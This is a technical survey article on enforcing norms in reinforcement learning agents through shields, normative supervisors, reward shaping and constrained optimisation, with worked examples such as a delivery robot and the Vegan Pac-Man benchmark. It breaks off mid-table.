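# Normative constraints in reinforcement learning agents: shields, norm supervisors, reward machines and constrained optimisation

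## Reward-maximising agents, norms and side constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers have used it to control robots and traffic lights, and to produce programs that play Go and StarCraft II at or above the level of human experts. The reward is a number that the designer chooses to represent success at the task, such as points in a game or parcels delivered. Anything the designer leaves out of that number has no effect on what the agent learns, so if the route with the most reward goes through a red light, training will tend to produce an agent that drives through it.

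A norm is a rule that makes an act or an outcome obligatory, forbidden or permitted. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give an ethical example (help an injured person), a social one (keep to the right lane when not passing) and a legal one (stop at a red light), and observe that such norms often do not match the behaviour that earns the most reward. Since about 2016, computer scientists and logicians have proposed methods for making agents comply with norms even when other behaviour would earn more reward. Most of this work takes the norms as given. Neufeld's TU Wien dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), does not distinguish between ethical, legal and social norms and treats compliance with all of them as one engineering problem.

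### The decision problem

The agent's task is a Markov decision process, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R gives the reward for that step. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes, in a way that will matter a good deal for norms, that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

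A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state (in some methods, a set of probabilities over actions). An agent that follows a policy collects a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return from taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. In every state, an optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q-value achievable by any policy.

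A delivery robot stands at a garden gate with a parcel for the house. It can roll onto the lawn or onto the path. From the lawn it can enter the hall directly by a side door or go round to the doormat at the front. The path leads only to the doormat, which leads to the hall. Each step gives a reward of −1, delivery in the hall adds 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The direct route over the lawn takes two steps, with rewards of −1 and +9, so its return is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The path takes three steps and returns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39. These returns are the optimal Q-values of the two actions at the gate, so a robot that maximises reward always takes the lawn.

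The robot need not know any of these numbers beforehand. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate of every Q-value and corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth (the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state) and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. During training the agent also sometimes takes a random action to find routes it has not tried. It can store its estimates in a table when the problem is small, but large problems use a neural network to approximate them, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. With either method, the agent represents the lawn only as a square with a high Q-value.

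Researchers connect states with rules using a labelling function L, which assigns to each state the set of basic facts true in it. In the garden, L gives {lawn} for the lawn, {wiped} for the doormat, {inside} for the hall, and the empty set for the gate and the path. Every judgement about whether the robot complied depends on these labels. Neufeld and colleagues concede that the existence of such a function is a strong assumption for many real-world problems, and suggest that object detection from images might supply it.

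### Kinds of norm

An obligation O(α | β) requires α whenever β holds. A prohibition F(α) is the obligation O(¬α), where ¬ means "not". The rule for the garden is F(lawn).

Permission can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted when no norm forbids it. A strong permission explicitly makes an exception to a norm, as when the owner says that the robot may cross the lawn while builders block the path. A new prohibition cancels a weak permission, but a strong permission can remain in force despite it. Neufeld points out that an agent can leave either kind of permission unused but cannot violate it.

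These norms regulate conduct. A set of norms may also contain constitutive norms, of the form "in context C, A counts as B", which link the terms in a rule to things an agent can detect. For example, a machine can't apply a ban on violating patient privacy to a particular file until another norm defines opening that file as a violation.

Obligations also differ in when they must be met. A punctual obligation applies at the moment its condition holds, such as the obligation to wear a helmet when riding a bicycle. A maintenance obligation, once triggered, requires α in every state until a deadline δ. An achievement obligation requires α at least once before δ. This three-way division comes from the 2026 paper. In the 2023 dissertation, the helmet example is a "maintenance obligation".

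A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent violates another norm. The standard example is a puzzle that the philosopher James Forrester published in 1984 and Neufeld restates. It has three premises: you ought not to murder; if you murder, you ought to murder gently; and you do murder. The sensible conclusion is that you ought to murder gently. But in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Murdering gently entails murdering, so the murderer is obliged both to murder and not to murder, which the logic treats as a contradiction.

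The robot can also have a duty of this kind. It must stay off the lawn, but if it has crossed the lawn, it must wipe its wheels before going in. Neufeld distinguishes two ways to read such a pair. On the compensatory reading, wiping makes up for the trespass, so the robot may cross any number of times if it wipes afterwards. On the sub-ideal reading, the trespass is still wrong, and wiping only keeps the robot from breaking a further rule. A designer has to choose a reading before judging any agent, because a robot that crosses and wipes every day does nothing wrong on the compensatory reading but commits a violation each day on the sub-ideal one.

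### Temporal logic and automata

An observer can check a punctual norm one state at a time, but needs a record of what came before to check a norm with a deadline. Researchers mostly express norms with deadlines in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Each formula is true or false of a whole trace, which is a sequence of label sets. "Always φ" is true if φ holds at every step, and "eventually φ" if it holds at some step. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before that one. A typical safety rule is "always not danger", and a typical task is "eventually goal". Because games and deliveries end, studies on norms often use a variant of the logic for finite traces.

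Neufeld and colleagues hold that no formula of temporal logic faithfully models an obligation, and that the logic cannot accommodate conflicting norms. If obligations to do α and not to do α are written as "always α" and "always not α", no trace can satisfy both formulas, yet people often have conflicting obligations. Neufeld and colleagues use the logic only to describe the circumstances in which an agent has broken a norm. Such a formula is called a violation specification. The idea descends from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in the 1950s analysed obligation in terms of the sanction that follows a breach.

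| Norm | The agent breaks it if | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: when β, then α | β holds and α does not | eventually (β and not α) |
| Maintenance: after β, keep α until δ | α fails before δ arrives | eventually (β and (not δ until not α)) |
| Achievement: after β, reach α before δ | δ arrives before α | eventually (β and (not α until δ)) |

A strong permission has its own formula, which specifies when the agent is exempt. Under the achievement formula, "not α until δ" never becomes true if the deadline never arrives, so a robot that stays on the lawn forever has not violated its duty to wipe its wheels before going inside.

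A computer can translate any formula of the finite-trace logic into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a trace one label set at a time and finishes in a final state exactly when the formula is true of the trace. The wheel-wiping rule has the violation specification "eventually (lawn and (not wiped until inside))". Its automaton needs three states, which we can call "clean", "muddy" and "violated", and it starts in "clean". Each cell below gives the state it moves to. The table omits combinations of labels because no square in the garden carries two.

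| State | reads no label | reads lawn | reads wiped | reads inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | muddy | clean | clean |
| muddy | muddy | muddy | clean | violated |
| violated (final) | violated | violated | violated | violated |

If the robot goes from the gate over the lawn into the hall, the automaton moves from "clean" to "muddy" to "violated". If the robot stops at the doormat on the way, the automaton returns to "clean" and stays there. In a garden this small, the last step alone is enough to detect the violation. If there were a porch between the lawn and the hall, however, the robot's position on the porch would not show whether its wheels were muddy, so neither the robot nor its reward function could take this into account. Pairing each state of the garden with the current state of the automaton adds the missing information, and the pairs satisfy the Markov assumption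 again.

### Side constraints

Moral philosophers have their own term for a limit on the pursuit of goals. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, distinguished two ways in which people's rights might bear on what someone should do. One could adopt the goal of keeping the total number of rights violations as low as possible, a position he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Or one could treat rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done". (Both phrases, from pages 28 and 29, appear in a set of reading questions from the University at Buffalo.)

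Minimising violations and obeying a side constraint can require different actions when one violation would prevent several. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who has provoked nobody. Someone whose goal is to minimise killings has reason to kill B. On Nozick's view A may not do it, even though W will then kill three people, because the constraint governs A's own actions and does not allow A to commit one violation to prevent W's. Preston-Roedder, in *Civic Trust*, defines a constraint as a moral principle that we should not violate even when violating it is the only way to prevent further similar violations or other, greater evils.

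Suppose the robot could keep three other robots off the lawn by crossing it once. A robot with the goal of minimising total crossings would cross it, whereas a robot under a side constraint against crossing would stay on the path. Showing that an engineered restriction keeps the robot off the lawn does not settle whether the restriction is a constraint in this sense.

### Vegan Pac-Man

Much of the experimental work on norms uses the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts roam. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018; later authors cite the 2019 version) trained an agent to play it in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. The agent gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for each step. Colliding with a ghost normally ends the game and loses the agent 500 points.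 For 40 frames after Pac-Man eats one of two special capsules, however, the ghosts are "scared": they move at half speed, and he can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost reappears at the centre of the maze in its normal, dangerous state.

A scared ghost is slow, harmless and worth as much as twenty dots. The maze has 97 dots, and Pac-Man can eat each of the two ghosts at most twice, once per capsule, so the ghosts are worth up to 800 points. Noothigattu and colleagues put the upper bound on the score at 2170, or 1370 if Pac-Man eats no ghosts. Ghosts therefore account for about 37 per cent of that bound, and an agent that learns from the score alone will learn to hunt them.

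The norm forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts. In the original study, the agent had to infer this from 100 demonstrations. The researchers generated these by training a second agent with a penalty of 1000 points for each ghost eaten, then making it move at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. Later studies state the norm explicitly. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, prohibit eating ghosts and call the game "Vegan Pac-Man". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) produces the same behaviour less directly, with norms that define benevolence and require Pac-Man to be benevolent.

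Pac-Man is useful for testing compliance with a norm against eating ghosts because violations are easy to count and the reward forgone is known, at up to 200 points for every ghost that Pac-Man leaves alone. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), which restates the original scoring, describes Pac-Man's behaviour as presumably ethical in so far as he does not eat ghosts. This is a thin sense of "ethical", since there is nothing wrong with eating a cartoon ghost, and the game would not work as a test of moral judgement.

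The Pac-Man game can also represent most of the norms defined above. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues combine the vegan prohibition with a strong permission to eat the blue ghost. They add an achievement obligation to eat some ghost before the score reaches 100, which directly conflicts with the prohibition, and a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for a turn after eating one. The meaning of "vegetarian" differs between papers. In the 2022 paper, a vegetarian Pac-Man must spare the blue ghost and may eat the orange one, while in the 2026 paper he may eat the blue one.

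Scores are even harder to compare, because the studies use two different mazes. The 2022 paper keeps the original layout of 20 by 11 squares with 97 pellets. The 2026 paper uses a maze of 5 by 18 squares with 55 pellets and a maximum score of 1795. Subtracting the same 800 points for ghosts leaves a vegan Pac-Man with at most 995 in the small maze. An average of 1200, which would be respectable for a vegan in the large maze, is therefore impossible in the small one. The incentive to eat ghosts also differs, since ghosts make up about 45 per cent of the maximum score in the small maze.

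### Where a norm can enter

A designer who wants to keep the robot off the lawn can intervene at four places, one of which is the set of available actions. A shield restricts this set to actions after which the agent can still satisfy a temporal-logic formula. The designer computes the shield in advance from that formula and a model of the environment. At the gate, the shield would remove "lawn" from the robot's options, and the robot would choose the best remaining action.

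Another is a judgement on each action, which a normative supervisor derives from an explicit base of norms, exceptions and priorities. The effect at the gate may be the same, but the supervisor reaches it by legal reasoning: this square is lawn, a norm forbids going on the lawn, and no exception applies today. In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues stress that their supervisor reasons while the agent is running. Someone can therefore change the norms without rebuilding the component, and when every available action breaks some norm, the supervisor can still identify the lesser evil.

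The designer can also leave every action available and change the reward. Crossing the lawn is worth 7.1 points to the robot and taking the path is worth 5.39, so a penalty of more than 1.71 points for stepping on the grass makes it take the path. With a smaller penalty, it still crosses the lawn and loses those points. For norms with deadlines, an automaton like the one above tracks when the penalty applies. Reward machines and restraining bolts work this way.

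Finally, a designer can build the norm into the optimisation problem itself. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected cost of violations, which is tracked separately from reward, within a set limit. A designer can also rank the norm above the task, so that no number of delivered parcels makes up for a trespass. In the constrained approach, the limit determines how often the agent may violate the norm. For example, a robot that crosses the lawn on one delivery in ten, chosen at random, stays within a limit of 0.1 expected crossings per delivery.

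## Shields that block actions before they are taken

Researchers first proposed shields in 2015 to keep conventional control systems from breaking a rule while they run. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted them to agents that learn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They require a shield to keep the agent from ever breaking the rule, in training or afterwards, and to forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation.

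The rule must be a safety property in the technical sense, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. "Never jump a red light" and "whenever a valve opens, keep it open for three seconds" both qualify. The punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations defined earlier also qualify, because each of their violation specifications becomes true at a definite moment. "Eventually deliver the parcel", with no deadline, does not qualify, because a robot that has not yet delivered it may still do so. Shields cannot handle conflicting norms, which temporal logic cannot accommodate.

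### A car that has to stop

A car is at distance d from a stop line and has speed v, both whole numbers. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 (never going below 0) and then moves forward by its new speed. It may stop on the line but must not pass it.

A car that brakes at every step moves v − 1, then v − 2, and so on down to 0. Its stopping distance is therefore

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

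and the car can still stop only if d is at least v(v − 1)/2. Suppose that d = 5 and v = 3. The stopping distance is 3, so the car is not yet in trouble, but only one of its three actions keeps it out of trouble:

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 2 | 3 | 1 | allows |
| hold | 3 | 2 | 3 | blocks |
| accelerate | 4 | 1 | 6 | blocks |

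None of these three actions takes the car over the line in this step, so a monitor that checked only the car's next position would allow them all. But if the car held its speed or accelerated, it would cross the line within two more steps, whatever it did next. After braking, the car is at distance 3 with speed 2, and the shield allows it to brake again or hold its speed.

### Computing the shield

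The stopping-distance formula depends on this car's simple physics. Alshiekh and colleagues give an algorithm for rules and environments in general. It starts from the rule, which the designer writes as an automaton like the one for wheel-wiping, marking some of its states as safe.

The designer also supplies a model of the environment, called an abstraction. This is a second automaton that reads the agent's actions and the labels of the states the agent reaches, and defines which sequences of these can occur. It contains no rewards or probabilities and can be much coarser than the real environment, but it must allow everything the real environment can do. For the car, the abstraction would be the rule for updating d and v.

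The algorithm then combines the two automata into a two-player game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks the next observation, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if the rule automaton never leaves its safe states. It also wins if the environment makes a move that the abstraction excludes, since no plan can cover such moves.

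Next, the algorithm computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. The standard procedure starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes those from which the environment can force the play out of the set, until there are none left to delete. In the car example, the first pass deletes the state d = 0, v = 2, because even braking would take the car over the line. The state d = 2, v = 3 survives the first pass, because braking brings the car exactly to the line. But the car arrives there with speed 2, the state just deleted, so the second pass deletes d = 2, v = 3. When the procedure ends, only states where d is at least v(v − 1)/2 remain.

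The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region. If g is the current state of the game, l the current observation and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows action a, then

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

In the garden, a shield for the wheel-wiping rule would let the robot drive onto the lawn, because the robot could still reach the doormat from there, but would then stop it from going through the side door.

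The environment has no real choices in the stop-line example, but it does if the car faces a traffic light that it must not pass on red. Suppose the light is green but could turn red at any later step, and the car is at distance 3 with speed 3. The shield allows the car to accelerate, because it then passes while the light is green, or to brake, because it can then stop if the light changes. The shield blocks only holding speed, because the car would reach the line at speed 3 when the light might be red. Since the game contains no probabilities, the shield blocks this option even if the light changes only once in a million steps.

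Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, while the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game for this problem has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

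### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act at either of two points. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one. In effect, the agent learns in a Markov decision process with the unsafe actions removed. The learning algorithm must therefore handle a set of actions that changes from state to state.

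In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses an action and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works even with an agent that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. During learning, however, the designer has to decide how the agent should value an action it chose but did not carry out. The designer can either punish the agent for choosing the unsafe action or credit that action with the reward earned by its safe replacement. If the unsafe action gets the credit, the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for all the rejected actions in a single step.

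### The guarantee and what it assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every run the agent, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the rule, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. This is because the run starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one action that stays inside the region for each possible observation, and the shield permits only those actions. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, that action would make a violation possible no matter what the agent did afterwards.

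Neither proof depends on the reward or on how the agent learns. The set of allowed actions stays the same however much reward the agent could get by crossing the stop line.

The proofs that a shield keeps an agent safe rest on several assumptions. The rule must be a safety property, and the agent must start in a state from which it can keep the rule. The abstraction must cover everything the environment can do, so the rule can fail only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. The labels must be correct, because the shield gets all its information about the environment from them. The environment must also carry out the action the shield lets through, and the shield must remain active. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shielding as a method that ensures provable safety, but this guarantee depends on these assumptions. Alshiekh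 and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

A further assumption, needed for learning but not for safety, is that the agent receives the shield's current state as part of its input, just as the garden robot needed the state of the wheel-wiping automaton. The environment and the shield together then form an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes still converges.

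A shield for a safety property also does not ensure that the agent completes its task. A car that stops well short of the line and stays there forever satisfies the property. A shield may even allow an action that traps the agent in a region from which it can never reach its goal. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this with specifications that also include goals the system must be able to reach repeatedly. The shield still allows exactly the actions that stay in the winning region, but that region now excludes states from which the agent can be forced into a loop that misses one of the goals.

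### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. The first was a pair of grid worlds, one 9-by-9 and one 15-by-9, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall. In the smaller grid it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and in the larger one it had to avoid hitting a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. An unshielded robot trained with a large penalty for violations never reached the maximum score. Among the shielded robots in the larger grid, only the one that ranked three actions and was not punished for unsafe ones found the optimal path.

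In the second setting, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but stay submerged while it had enough oxygen and had not yet picked up a diver. The shield prevented all violations and did not affect the score. In the water tank, all agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it significantly sooner.

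The setup of these tests nearly guarantees that the proof's assumptions hold. The grid-world abstractions were exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only screen images, but the shield read its inputs, including oxygen level and depth, directly from the simulator. The absence of violations therefore confirms that the method works when its model and labels are right. The more informative finding is that blocking actions rarely slowed learning and often sped it up.

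### Shields for a world with chance

Classical shields become impractical when outcomes are uncertain. If every action carries some risk of disaster, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. If exactly one action is free of risk, the shield forces the agent to take it, even if the others carry very little risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018; revised version published 2020) therefore proposes a shield that compares actions by their risk.

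The risk of an action, val(a), is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible from then on. Jansen and colleagues compute it by probabilistic model checking, a set of techniques for calculating the probability that a system satisfies a temporal-logic formula. A threshold δ between 0 and 1 determines which actions the shield allows:

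allow a if δ · val(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any available action

With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any. With δ = 0.5, it may take an action up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the limit is 2 per cent if the safest action has a 1 per cent risk and 80 per cent if it has a 40 per cent risk. The shield always leaves the agent at least one action, because the safest one passes. But if the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries some risk.

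Jansen and colleagues leave the task out of the model to keep the calculation manageable. They tested their shields on Pac-Man, where the shield protects Pac-Man from the ghosts, the reverse of the vegan norm. The larger maze described earlier has 97 dots, and so 2⁹⁷ combinations of eaten and uneaten dots, none of which affects whether a ghost catches him. Leaving out such details made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. The ghosts' movements do matter, and the researchers estimate their probabilities from observations in small arenas.

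Choosing δ involves trading off safety against reward. A strict shield restricts exploration and can leave the agent with a poor policy. Jansen and colleagues suggest that accepting small risks in the short term may make exploration more efficient and so reduce risk in the long term. The shield stores the risks in a table, so the designer can change δ while the agent is running. In Pac-Man and in a warehouse with service robots, shielded agents committed fewer violations, performed better and needed "orders of magnitude fewer episodes" to learn.

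### From a single step to a whole run

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a run. Suppose that at every step the agent can choose between a safe action that pays little and a lucrative one with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A shield that blocks actions with a risk above 1 per cent lets the lucrative one through every time, because it calculates the risk as if the agent will be careful from then on. An agent that maximises reward may well take the lucrative action every time, and over 100 steps the probability of disaster is

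1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues would block the lucrative action here, since the alternative carries no risk. But it fails in the same way when some risk is unavoidable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. An agent passes three points, and at the third it faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster whatever it does. At each of the first two, it can either play safe or take an action that adds a separate 10 per cent chance of disaster. The safest run has a risk of 10 per cent. Taking one risky action and otherwise playing safe has a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. This is less than twice the minimum, so with δ = 0.5 the shield allows the risky action at both points. But an agent that takes it both times has a risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 per cent.

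Heck and colleagues then ask whether any shield can be both safe and maximally permissive. A shield is safe if every agent under it has at most a probability ν of reaching a bad state over the whole run. It is maximally permissive if it never interferes with an agent whose policy already stays within that limit. The classical shield is both when ν is 0, but they prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1 there is a five-state decision problem in which no shield is both.

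The proof uses a simple example. Let ν be 50 per cent, and suppose that chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, one action leads to certain disaster and the other to safety. A policy that picks the disastrous action on only one side has a total risk of 50 per cent, which is acceptable. A policy that picks it on both sides has an unacceptable risk of 100 per cent. When the agent picks the disastrous action on the left, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it allows the action on the left and, by the same reasoning, on the right, it lets the unacceptable policy through.

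A designer therefore has to compromise. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it did not take. In the coin-toss example, this shield allows the disastrous action on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those branches. It keeps every agent within the limit, but in the example it always blocks both disastrous actions. Heck and colleagues' saturated shields fall between these two. They keep every agent within the limit and could not allow any more policies without breaking it. In the example, one saturated shield allows the disastrous action only on the left and another only on the right, and the limit itself gives no reason to prefer either shield.

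Heck and colleagues approximate saturated shields by starting from the classical shield and adding choices that agents actually make, as long as the total risk stays within the bound ν. They can take these choices from a log file (offline) or collect them while the agent is running (online). The online version must wait until the end of an episode to add choices, because updating the shield mid-episode can allow an unsafe policy.

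They tested the shields on grid worlds with slippery floors or flying drones and on a power-management task in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. For agents trained for reward alone, the table shows the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. It covers power management with ν = 0.05 and one of the drone-delivery tasks with ν = 0.2. The additive shield modifies Jansen and colleagues' shield to compare risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

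| Shield | Power: risk | Power: choices allowed | Drone: risk | Drone: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.479 | all | 0.240 | all |
| classical | 0.000 | 77.1% | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| additive | 0.479 | all | 0.240 | all |
| online | 0.047 | 83.9% | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| offline | 0.050 | 84.8% | 0.200 | 65.6% |

The additive shield had no effect in either task, and in many of the other tests it behaved either as if there were no shield or exactly like the classical one. The offline shield used the whole risk allowance in both tasks and, in the drone task, allowed about three times as many choices as the classical shield. The shields needed little computation, and even the online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second. But the new guarantee requires complete knowledge of the Markov decision process, including exact probabilities, whereas a classical shield requires only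 knowledge of which transitions are possible. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) also gives strict guarantees on the probability of avoiding unsafe states, and likewise assumes that the safety-relevant dynamics are known.

### Building a model, or doing without one

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) argues that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields because they lack the tools to connect shields to their software and the expertise to write formal models. It provides a Python library for the first problem. For the second, it extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles and hostile agents, and generates the formal model automatically from each environment. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold. If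 every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

They trained agents in two of these worlds and averaged the results over five runs. In the first world, the agent had to reach a goal near lava, on tiles where it slipped north or south with a probability of 0.1. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. Some violations are expected because a threshold above zero permits some risk at every step. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

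In the second world, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shield used a threshold of 0 and allowed for any move the adversary might make, as in the classical game. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and its reward stayed low. Pranger and Könighofer present these results as learning curves, without totals. In both worlds, the model matched the environment by construction. Their tool lists every state of the model, which restricts it to small problems.

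Another line of work does without a model of how the environment changes. Probabilistic logic shields, which other researchers introduced in 2023, use a logic program to calculate the probability that an action is safe in the next step. They then multiply the agent's probability of choosing each action by that number and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P(safe | s)

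Here π(a | s) is the agent's original probability of taking action a in state s, and P(safe | s) is the overall probability that its next action is safe. Such a shield makes dangerous actions less likely and rules out only those that are certain to be unsafe. If it checks only one step ahead, it also has the same weakness as the simple monitor in the stop-line example. With the car at distance 5 and speed 3, it would treat braking, holding and accelerating as equally safe.

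*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to options, which are sequences of actions that the agent commits to as a unit, such as driving to the next junction. The probability that an option is safe is the product of the probabilities that its individual steps are safe, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. Computing that average exactly would require a model, so Ascari and colleagues estimate it with a "safety critic", a neural network that learns from observed steps much as Q-learning estimates rewards. The shield then reweights the options by these estimates.

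The method was tested in LogiCity, a simulated town where an agent has to reach a goal. In half of the episodes, it is school time and pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The larger of the two maps, which measures 43 by 43 squares, also contains a military zone that the agent must never enter. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, like a car that is slow to respond. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if it breaks a rule. Each result is an average over ten runs.

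On the large map, agents whose safety critic had been trained in advance committed almost no violations. Agents that trained the critic while learning the task committed 87 per cent fewer violations than agents that used the same options without a shield, and 83 per cent fewer than agents that used a Lagrangian method, a form of constrained optimisation. Agents with the action-level shield also committed few violations, but they never learned to reach the goal. They did learn to reach it on the small map, where option shielding led to 98 per cent fewer violations than the action-level shield when the critic was trained in advance, and 75 per cent fewer when it was trained during the task.

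These reductions are large but lack a classical guarantee, because the critic's estimates can be wrong and reweighting leaves most unsafe options possible. Ascari and colleagues also supplied correct rules, noise-free sensors and a ready-made set of four options. The near-zero count applies to an agent whose critic had already learned from earlier trips through the town.

### Shielding in training and in use

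The clearest benefit of shielding an agent from the start of training is that it does not have to break rules to learn which actions are dangerous. From the first training step, a classical shield with an accurate model prevents every violation. Probabilistic and learned shields allow some violations, but usually far fewer than occur without a shield.

Shielding during training also tends to speed up learning, because the agent has fewer actions to try and its episodes are less likely to end in a crash before it reaches a goal. The speedup ranges from none in *Seaquest* to the orders of magnitude that Jansen and colleagues report. Shielding can also hurt learning, as it did for the robots that settled on a suboptimal path in the larger grid world.

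A designer can instead add a post-posed shield to an agent that has already been trained. The classical guarantee still covers the agent's behaviour in use, since the proof does not depend on how the agent learned. It does not cover violations during training, which may be harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a public road. The agent may also lose reward, because it learned its route with every action available and may perform badly in the states the shield diverts it to. The experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues and of Pranger and Könighofer do not measure this loss, because their only comparison is between agents trained with a shield and agents that never had one.

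## Normative supervisors that reason from a rule base

A normative supervisor filters the agent's actions, as a shield does, but it works out which actions are permitted at every step from an explicit list of norms. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), describes one added to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues extended the design in 2022 and tested it in batches of 1,000 games. These tests also measure how much worse an agent performs when it has to obey a filter that was not used in its training, a question the shielding experiments left open.

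The supervisor sits between the module that identifies the current state and the policy that picks an action. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the available actions (some or all of north, south, east, west and stop). It acts preemptively, in the sense used in the previous section, by passing only the actions that comply with the norms to the policy, which takes the one with the highest Q-value.

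### A logic with exceptions

The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic, in which further information can overturn a conclusion. A theory in this logic consists of facts, three kinds of rules and a priority relation between rules. The conclusion of a strict rule (→) follows without exception, whereas that of a defeasible rule (⇒) follows unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defeater (⇝) cannot establish an obligation, but it can stop a defeasible rule from establishing the opposite obligation, which makes it suitable for expressing strong permissions.

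The owner of the garden might write these three rules for the delivery robot:

| Rule | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
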